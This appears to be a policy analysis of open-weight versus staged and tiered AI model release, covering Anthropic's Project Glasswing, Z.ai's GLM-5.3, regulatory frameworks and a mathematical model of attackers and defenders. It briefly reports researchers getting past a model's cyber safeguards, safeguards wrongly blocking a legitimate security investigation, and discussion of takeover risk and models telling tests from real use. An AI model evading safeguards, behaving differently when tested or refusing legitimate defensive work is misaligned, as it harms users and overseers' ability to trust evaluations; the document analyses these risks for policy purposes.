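Anthropic sells access to closed models, so critics suspect its motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accuses it of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Amodei admits that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect US AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal.

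Anthropic's business model does not settle whether its position is self-interested. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter although they depend on the same business model. Mishcon de Reya considers the exemption for smaller developers a genuine attempt to answer the charge of self-interest, but does not want AI labs to set the thresholds alone. That condition is sensible, because a badly chosen threshold could burden smaller competitors even if Anthropic's concerns are sincere.

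Some researchers with no commercial model to protect also worry about open weights. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has gone further than Anthropic by calling for a ban on open-source models. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, by Balakrishnan and McIntyre, quotes him comparing the release of big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio said that once open models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can prevent bad actors from using them. But he also said that open weights help safety research, including his own group's, and spread power more widely.

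Few people who worry about AI catastrophe are campaigning against open weights. Astral Codex Ten reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral, and that there is no known case of one making the issue central to its activism.

### Foreign models and users who lose access

A country's developers can withhold only their own models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Mishcon de Reya concludes that keeping weights closed may gain time but will not change the long-term outcome. Someone who favours closure can accept this and still think a delay of some months is worthwhile.

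Amodei responds that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. There are some signs that China might cooperate. *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* (Park, 2026) reports that the Chinese government was considering limits on openness. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses certain danger thresholds. But their framework appeared in November, after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, so it is too early to know whether the company will withhold a model because of it.

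Users of closed models also risk losing access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Four days later, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence. Fable later became available to everyone again, but the technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntarily complying with a programme that lets the government control who gets frontier models.

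Safeguards can block legitimate users by mistake. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, Claude's safeguards misclassified the company's analysis as an attempted attack, and CBS News reports that the company used open models instead. Giving verified defenders a less restricted version might have solved Hugging Face's problem, but it would not protect a foreign company from another government directive. Keeping weights closed does less harm if developers do it only for dangerous models, since users can keep a less capable open model in reserve.

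### Power in a few hands

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Bengio also fears this concentration, and in his talk he described a future in which a couple of countries and a few companies have made superintelligent AI safe but use it to dominate everyone else. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Bengio called for such cooperation after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026.

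One can therefore take this danger seriously and still prefer public oversight of closed models to publishing them. Bostrom's analysis partly supports this view. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours those who are already rich and powerful. He was not certain of this, because shared knowledge might also let a small group make the last breakthrough. Relying on oversight is also a problem, because no international body yet controls access to these models, and in June one government decided on its own who could use them.

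### Can published weights stay under control?

Loss of control means an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop it. Astral Codex Ten argues that open-weight AI is "impossible to permanently align", since anyone can download a well-behaved model and retrain it. Bengio worries that someone who wants humanity to disappear could give a very powerful open model goals that conflict with ours. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, warns that a careful company can control only its own systems, while many other people will run open models with few precautions. The author sees no plan for dealing with that, but does not support regulating open models today.

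Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see "no substantial evidence" that it increases this risk compared with proprietary release. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is compatible with Astral Codex Ten's concession that nobody, including the big companies, currently knows how to align AI. Retraining can undo a model's alignment, but this adds to the overall danger only if closed models are safer to begin with. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because no AI has yet escaped human control on a scale that would test the question.

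If companies learn to align closed models, Astral Codex Ten expects those models' lead of about six months over open ones to give the world time to prepare for dangerous open models. The February post disputes this, arguing that neutralising the threat would take something like worldwide surveillance of people who run open models, which governments could not set up in time and might abuse.

Open weights might even reduce the risk. The 2025 essay estimates 100,000 deaths a year from biological misuse, but still argues that publication at that level of ability would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers can modify the weights and study the model's internal workings, and the public learns what AI can do. The essay puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a slight reduction would matter a lot. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction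 by 0.00125 percentage points would save 100,000 lives on average. If publication raised the chance by that amount, it would cause 100,000 deaths on average. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with small ones, so publishing the weights of the largest models might help them very little.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, sees the greater danger in the leading labs' internal models. These are further ahead in AI research, and the labs have the computing power to build their successors. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants frontier AI development stopped. That goes much further than Anthropic's proposals, but it does not require a ban on open weights.

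The essay predicts that publishing weights will become harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.5, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Developers would need to recognise those abilities before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that this is getting harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

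## The case for staged and tiered release

A developer has many options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them closed for good. With staged release, it gives the model to some people before others. With tiered release, it first tests the model's capabilities and risks, then uses the results to set how open the model may be. It can also combine the two, for example by releasing a model in stages because its test results were worrying.

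### Why it matters who is asking

Structured access means people may use a model only on conditions the developer sets. The developer may ask for proof of identity, limit which tasks are allowed, keep logs, and revoke access. Differential access means these conditions vary by user. A bank's security team might be able to ask for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), while an anonymous customer could not.

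Tiered access suits cybersecurity because a request often looks the same whoever sends it. A tester who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous and a thief who wants to use it may both ask for the exploit. A filter that reads only the request has to block both or neither. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, Claude's safeguards blocked requests from its investigators. A provider that knows who is asking can also consider that when deciding whether to allow a request.

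Defender-first release also gives defenders a head start. If a software company repairs a flaw before attackers get a model that can find it, attackers cannot exploit the flaw in updated copies. The benefit depends on defenders using the time to make repairs, and on attackers not finding a substitute for the model in the meantime.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began a defender-first release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100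 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners used the model through hosted services, so the weights stayed closed.

The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

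Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available to the public.

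Mozilla owns Firefox's code and can send repairs straight to users. Progress was much slower in open-source projects that depend on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of them with the model, which reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

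Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were recent, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Over three weeks, business customers used an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The comparison suggests that lack of access to the strongest model did not hold up repairs in open-source software.

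Outsiders have had trouble checking the programme's achievements. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, used a wider count of 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and found only 97 confirmed patches, or about 6%. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Mozilla's result is evidence against this, but it is not a controlled comparison, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

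The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and could not reconcile it with Anthropic's claim that maintainers had fixed 421 of them. One list had 82 entries from the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and another had 70. Unannounced repairs could explain why few fixes appear in the catalogue, but not why the lists disagree. VulnCheck still considers models like Anthropic's very useful for finding flaws. A defender-first release requires some secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but this secrecy leaves the public relying on the developer's own figures for months.

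### From selected partners to the public

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company was hurrying because it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards.

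In the same post, Anthropic conceded that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain questions, including ones about cybersecurity and biology, to the older Opus 4.8.

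In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains the quick change. It had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and it set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It still could not separate attackers from defenders precisely, so it accepted that the public version would turn away some honest users and relied on vetting to give trusted defenders the access that version withheld.

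Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that day.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a widely used product over a narrow bypass, but supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic later found in tests that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.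 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The order may have been an overreaction, but it showed that a developer can reverse a step in a staged release while the weights remain closed. Anthropic withdrew a public model within a day, changed its safeguards and brought it back.

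Access to the less restricted models has widened since then. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public in September but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In October Anthropic replaced invitations with a programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

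### GLM-5.3: two weeks before the weights

Z.ai used a staged release for GLM-5.3, whose weights it intended to publish. It announced the model, made by training GLM-5.2 further, on 14 August 2026. Z.ai wrote in the model card that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately trained it to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's ability to exploit them rose further than Z.ai had intended.

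In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find and confirm flaws. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

Z.ai released the model in three steps. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled environments. Z.ai then sold access through subscriptions and an API but withheld the weights. It had said it would publish them in about two weeks, after finishing security checks and strengthening the safeguards, and they were available by early September. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai also promised to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

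Z.ai presented the plan as a fairer version of Glasswing. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also published a ledger that, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay open weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a detached observer, but Kimi K3's release a month earlier supports his claim, because Moonshot AI had attributed its eleven-day wait to technical preparations.

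The two-week delay gave Z.ai time for tests and gave its partners a short head start. But maintainers in Glasswing took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, so few repairs that began after 14 August can have reached users before the weights did. Once the weights were published, Z.ai could no longer reserve sensitive functions for verified users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that the company acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the weights. By late September, Anthropic's researchers had reported that GLM-5.3 had no meaningful safeguards.

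Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's article suggests such alarm may be exaggerated. It cites a July test of Kimi K3 by American and British government institutes, in which the model never achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with safeguards off, averaged 20. But K3's results are a poor guide to the abilities of GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests.

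### Who chooses, and who is left out

In both releases, a company decided which defenders to help first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI also vets the researchers and organisations that want to use its most capable cyber models. A company in this position could favour its customers or investors, and a bank with access gains an advantage over one without it.

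Anthropic selected organisations partly by how much harm an attack on them would do. It estimated that for most of those it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm is a reasonable criterion, but outsiders cannot tell how consistently the company applied it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. Published criteria and a right of appeal would also help, and would be quicker to set up.

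Small defenders have a stronger complaint, because Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200 organisations had access in June. The gap in protection is somewhat smaller than that, since a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A village clinic benefits from Mozilla's 271 fixes without using Mythos, but those fixes don't help if its weakness is a badly configured server or a program written by a local contractor. Free access wouldn't help the clinic much either if it has nobody to act on the results.

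Admitting more defenders also raises the risk of a leak, which can't be undone if they hold the weights. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200, and 86% with 2,000. A developer that wants to include small defenders therefore has good reason to host the model for them.

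Leaks of findings are a separate danger, because a list of thousands of unpatched flaws is valuable even to an attacker who has no access to the model. Each new partner in a defender-first release may hold such a list, and Anthropic requires organisations to meet security standards before it adds them.

### Letting tests decide

So far the developer has decided whether and when to move to the next stage of a release. Supporters of tiered release want a rule set in advance, so that a company cannot simply lower its standards when a rival publishes a better model.

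Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose such a rule in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They would leave most models open. They suggest letting only credentialed researchers download a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already control access to sensitive data in this way. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

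In their framework, Tse and colleagues set out a more detailed scheme. They ask developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it. Among people, they distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI company.
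- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible, especially at the step that would otherwise stop an attacker.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, through measures such as stronger computer security and screening of DNA orders.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can safely absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that capacity. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable in two years, if hospitals and power companies improved their defences in the meantime. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge overall whether a release crosses the threshold, rather than set a pass mark for each item.

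A difficulty with this test is that resilience varies between countries, and a developer cannot publish weights only to those that are ready. A developer that judges the risk by the resilience of a rich country with good computer security will underestimate the danger in less resilient ones.

The judgement places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. These zones resemble the tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, although Özcan and colleagues do not use the colours.

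| Assessed risk | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Green: publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices | Publish the weights |
| Intermediate | Yellow: release in stages, admit vetted researchers, restrict uses, or host the model while evaluating the weights | Let verified researchers download the model, or provide a sandbox |
| High | Red: suspend or postpone release and assess the model again | Withhold the model, perhaps indefinitely |

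The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there is credible evidence that its developer can effectively reduce the risks. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh the added risk of openness against its added benefit, and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. If the evidence is unclear, the first rule keeps the weights closed, while the second may allow the developer to publish them.

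They also differ on who should set the standard. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as biology. Under the framework, the developer decides, though Tse and colleagues recommend an outside audit for open models that surpass the best closed ones. A company that gains attention and customers by publishing strong models has an incentive to rate its own model yellow rather than red.

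### Why the limits are lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Publishing the weights removes the provider's controls, gives the model to every kind of user at once, and lets a well-resourced group train it further.

Suppose a company would stop offering a hosted model to the public if it scored 70 on a test of attack skill. Another model scores 55 as released, but an expert team could raise its score to 70 with further training. The second model might be acceptable behind the company's controls. If it were released for download, however, anyone who obtained the altered copy would have a model that scores 70, with no account checks. The limit for publication would therefore have to be 55 or lower. These scores are only an illustration, and the framework doesn't specify how much lower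 the limit should be, so two developers could follow it faithfully and set very different limits.

Under the framework, developers may also be able to raise the limits later if outsiders who study open models become good at spotting threats.

Tse and colleagues want developers to test a model again after any material change, including changes to its training methods or the tools it can use. For example, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but double the exploit score, so a company that relied on its tests of GLM-5.2 would have missed the increase.

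Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3's release as a practical example of choosing a suitable channel. But the release also shows a gap in the idea of a yellow zone, because delay does not make the weights less capable. If a model is too risky to publish on 14 August, it is still too risky two weeks later unless tests have been reassuring, the developer has made the model safer in a way that lasts, or defenders have reduced the harm it can do. A staged release that ends on a fixed date regardless only postpones the risk. Z.ai tied publication to finishing its checks, which is better than a fixed date, but a stronger rule would state beforehand which results would stop publication.

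### What governments require

Anthropic's pre-release testing with the US government is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop describes as scaled back. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It wants strong regulation to replace such promises and to apply equally to all frontier developers.

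The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was compulsory, but it was an export control on two named products rather than a general rule about releases. In its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it an escalation in the use of such controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. A hosted service could build such checks, but they would be pointless for weights that anyone can copy.

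American officials test Chinese open models, but outside testing can come too late to affect publication, as it did with GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It judged the model's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. The assessment was still useful to defenders and to companies considering the model. In August Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.

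The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models whether or not their weights are open, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 helps developers comply. An open licence does not exempt a developer from the rules if its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers. As Tse and colleagues summarise the code, such a developer must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a published model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its abilities or risks. This at least gives regulators someone to hold responsible, if they can identify the person.

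Because developers cannot easily monitor open models after release, the code emphasises pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. It does not require staged release. Özcan and colleagues feared that enforcement might bring rigorous scrutiny of closed models but little of equally capable open ones.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and say less about testing for unexpected abilities. A national standards committee, TC260, has since recommended, but not required, that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, state which uses they prohibit, and tell users about the risks of a downloaded model. Beijing was considering firmer limits on openness this year, which could stop a Chinese release in a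 way that no American or European rule can.

### Rules that stop at the border

A tiered rule does little if a developer in another country publishes an equally dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues described this problem in 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks, was available to anyone as open weights. General benchmarks do not measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so R1 may have been safer than the comparison suggests, but nobody could tell without a common test for that danger.

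Restrictions in one country can increase demand for another country's models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, DeepLearning.AI's article on GLM-5.2, argues that open models become more attractive as the American government and American companies restrict access to American ones. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 in June had good reason to prepare a replacement that no government could switch off.

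Governments have some influence over how foreign models spread. Many people download weights from Hugging Face, an American company, and Tse and colleagues see identity checks on such platforms as one of the main remaining controls. A US law could require these checks. But ModelScope, a Chinese platform, also distributes open models, and people who upload altered versions do not reliably keep the original restrictions.

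Practices can spread to places where a country's laws do not apply. No American rule required Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3, yet it gave security partners early access and described its plans in language that, according to Baptista and Chen, echoed Glasswing's. A Chinese company may find it easier to do this voluntarily than under pressure from Washington. The two-week delay was also a small commercial sacrifice, much smaller than suspending a model indefinitely while a competitor publishes.

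Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to agree on tests and thresholds, so that developers face similar questions wherever they are based. But the institutes have different mandates. Britain's concentrates on advanced models, while Singapore's appeared more interested in particular applications. The institutes would also need to agree on what happens to an open model that fails a shared test.

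## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a dual-use model delays only those who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. It does little to slow a spy agency that can steal the weights or anyone who can manage with a free Chinese model, but a hospital with two security staff may have no alternative.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. The idea became central to the American debate about open weights in 2024. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected that much research on misuse showed what an open model could do without comparing it with a closed model or an ordinary web search. They proposed six steps for assessing a threat: describe it, establish how serious it is without open models, list the existing defences, show what an open model adds,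 ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied the steps to earlier studies of biological weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse, and found that most had not established any marginal risk.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same standard in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It compared open weights with closed models and older technologies, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It also advised the government to keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. These conclusions are out of date because they concerned models far weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but people still use the method.

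Its main weakness is that small increases in risk accumulate. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise the total risk considerably even if each one adds little, a concern Tse and colleagues share. Suppose each of 20 releases makes successful attacks 5% more likely than the one before. Each time, reviewers would find a small marginal risk because they count the earlier releases among the "existing tools", yet after the twentieth release attacks would be about 2.7 times as likely as at the start. Reviewers can detect this accumulated risk by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier. But if the other 19 models are already public, nobody can withdraw them, and withholding the twentieth prevents only the last 5% increase.

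Moonshot AI used similar reasoning for Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still did better than K3. Closed models keep improving, so if the frontier includes them, Moonshot could follow this rule with every release and still give attackers a better private tool each time.

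### Three groups and their waiting times

A single figure for marginal risk also hides differences between people. Commey separates three groups in a mathematical model of release:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds its model.
- **Opportunistic attackers** mostly lack the means to do so. Their number grows as public access gets easier.
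- **Defenders** are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect their own systems.

The developer already has a dual-use model and chooses among four policies. It can keep access controlled, or give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights. It can also publish them immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the default safeguards, so the safeguards deter only opportunists.

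If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey models the wait with an exponential distribution, so a group's chance of getting a substitute in the next month is the same however long it has already waited. The distribution's only parameter is the rate *λ* (lambda), and the average wait is 1/*λ* years, so a group with a rate of 0.5 waits two years on average. Rates for independent routes add, so a group that could get a foreign model at a rate of 0.5 or steal one at a rate of 0.3 has a total rate of 0.8 and an average wait of 15 months.

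Whether another model can substitute for a withheld one depends on the task. A model that is good at finding software flaws may be unable to carry out an intrusion from start to finish, so the same group can wait a short time for one ability and a long time for another.

### What release adds by a given date

Let *q* stand for how useful the model is to a group. If the developer withholds it, the chance that the group has a substitute by time *t* is 1 − exp(−*λt*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If the developer publishes the weights, Commey treats the group as having the model for certain. Release therefore adds

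*q* × [1 − (1 − exp(−*λt*))] = *q* × exp(−*λt*).

The expected loss from withholding a model from a group, at a given date, is the group's usefulness multiplied by the chance that it would still be waiting for a substitute. This loss is smaller if the group finds substitutes faster or the date is further away.

Commey compares two cases over one year. In one, attackers get a substitute for the withheld model at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both (*q* = 1). Without release, attackers have an 18% chance of getting a substitute within the year, and defenders have a 78% chance. Release adds exp(−0.2) = 0.819 to the attackers' expected capability and exp(−1.5) = 0.223 to the defenders'. The attackers gain about 3.7 times as much because withholding would have delayed them more.

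In the other case the attackers are faster, with a rate of 2 against the defenders' 0.5. If the model were equally useful to both, release would add 0.135 for attackers and 0.607 for defenders, which is the result advocates of openness have in mind. But attackers gain more than defenders once the model is about 4.5 times as useful to them, and at five times their gain is 0.677.

The answer can also depend on the date chosen. With the same numbers, defenders gain more than attackers at 14 months (0.56 against 0.48), because the attackers would probably have found a substitute by then anyway. Two reviewers who agree on every input could still disagree about who gains more if one looks one year ahead and the other looks two.

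If opportunistic attackers' rate is close to zero, exp(−*λt*) is close to 1, and release gives them nearly the full value of the model. Publishing weights could therefore help defenders more than it helps a spy agency and still do harm overall, by equipping thousands of people who had no other way to get the capability. The formula measures only added capability, so anyone who uses it still has to estimate how much harm an attacker does, and how much a defender prevents, with each added unit.

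Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the developer's model. Withholding the model does not change what that state can do, but it may leave defenders worse equipped. Preventing some other harm, such as opportunistic misuse or an irreversible loss, can still be a good reason to withhold it.

### When a head start protects anyone

A defender-first release works only if defenders finish protecting themselves in time. Let *μ* (mu) be the rate at which they do so, *λ* the rate at which sophisticated attackers get a substitute, and *T* the length of the head start in years. The chance that a typical defender finishes before attackers get a substitute and before the weights become public is

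*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*T*)].

The fraction is the chance that the defender beats the attackers if the race has no time limit. The part in square brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the head start ends.

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*λ* = 4), and the head start lasts one year. The defenders' chance of success is then 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11.0%. Even an unlimited head start would raise it only to about 11.1%. If defenders worked as fast as attackers, a one-year head start would give them a chance of about 50%.

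Short head starts depend even more on the defenders' speed. In Commey's baseline simulation, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. A two-week head start, roughly what Z.ai gave with GLM-5.3, would succeed about 9% of the time. If defenders needed only two weeks on average, it would succeed about 62% of the time. Project Glasswing's maintainers patched serious flaws in about two weeks on average, but that figure excludes the time needed to find and check a flaw beforehand and to install the update afterwards.

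The formula covers one typical defender, and Commey leaves out leaks from the selected partners and repairs that fail. A head start that protects a few large companies can therefore look successful while most organisations remain exposed. Commey recommends tying public release to results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise install them, since a developer can learn little from the number of months that have passed.

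### Four policies in a simulation

Commey compares the four policies by adding up each one's benefits and subtracting the harm and any irreversible loss, counting near-term results more heavily than later ones. Harm rises faster than the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, so one large gap is worse than two small ones. Besides the baseline, the simulation covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including attackers' speed, the amount of opportunistic misuse and how much safeguards hinder honest users.

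| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Defender-first release wins narrowly at the baseline, with a head start of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the simulation allowed.

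Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of the input combinations that Commey chose to include. That share is not the probability that they are the best policy, because the inputs are illustrative assumptions and other choices give quite different figures. With narrower input ranges, controlled access comes first in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it comes first in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

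Attackers' speed, the quantity in the paper's title, is only one of several influences on the result. Controlled access wins 25.3% of the combinations in the quarter of the range where attackers are slowest to find substitutes, and 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse makes a bigger difference, raising controlled access's share from 2.5% in the lowest quarter to 38.2% in the highest. That share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as openness's other benefits, such as privacy and competition, increase. The share won by safeguarded open weights rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the extra protection from having many independent defenders increases.

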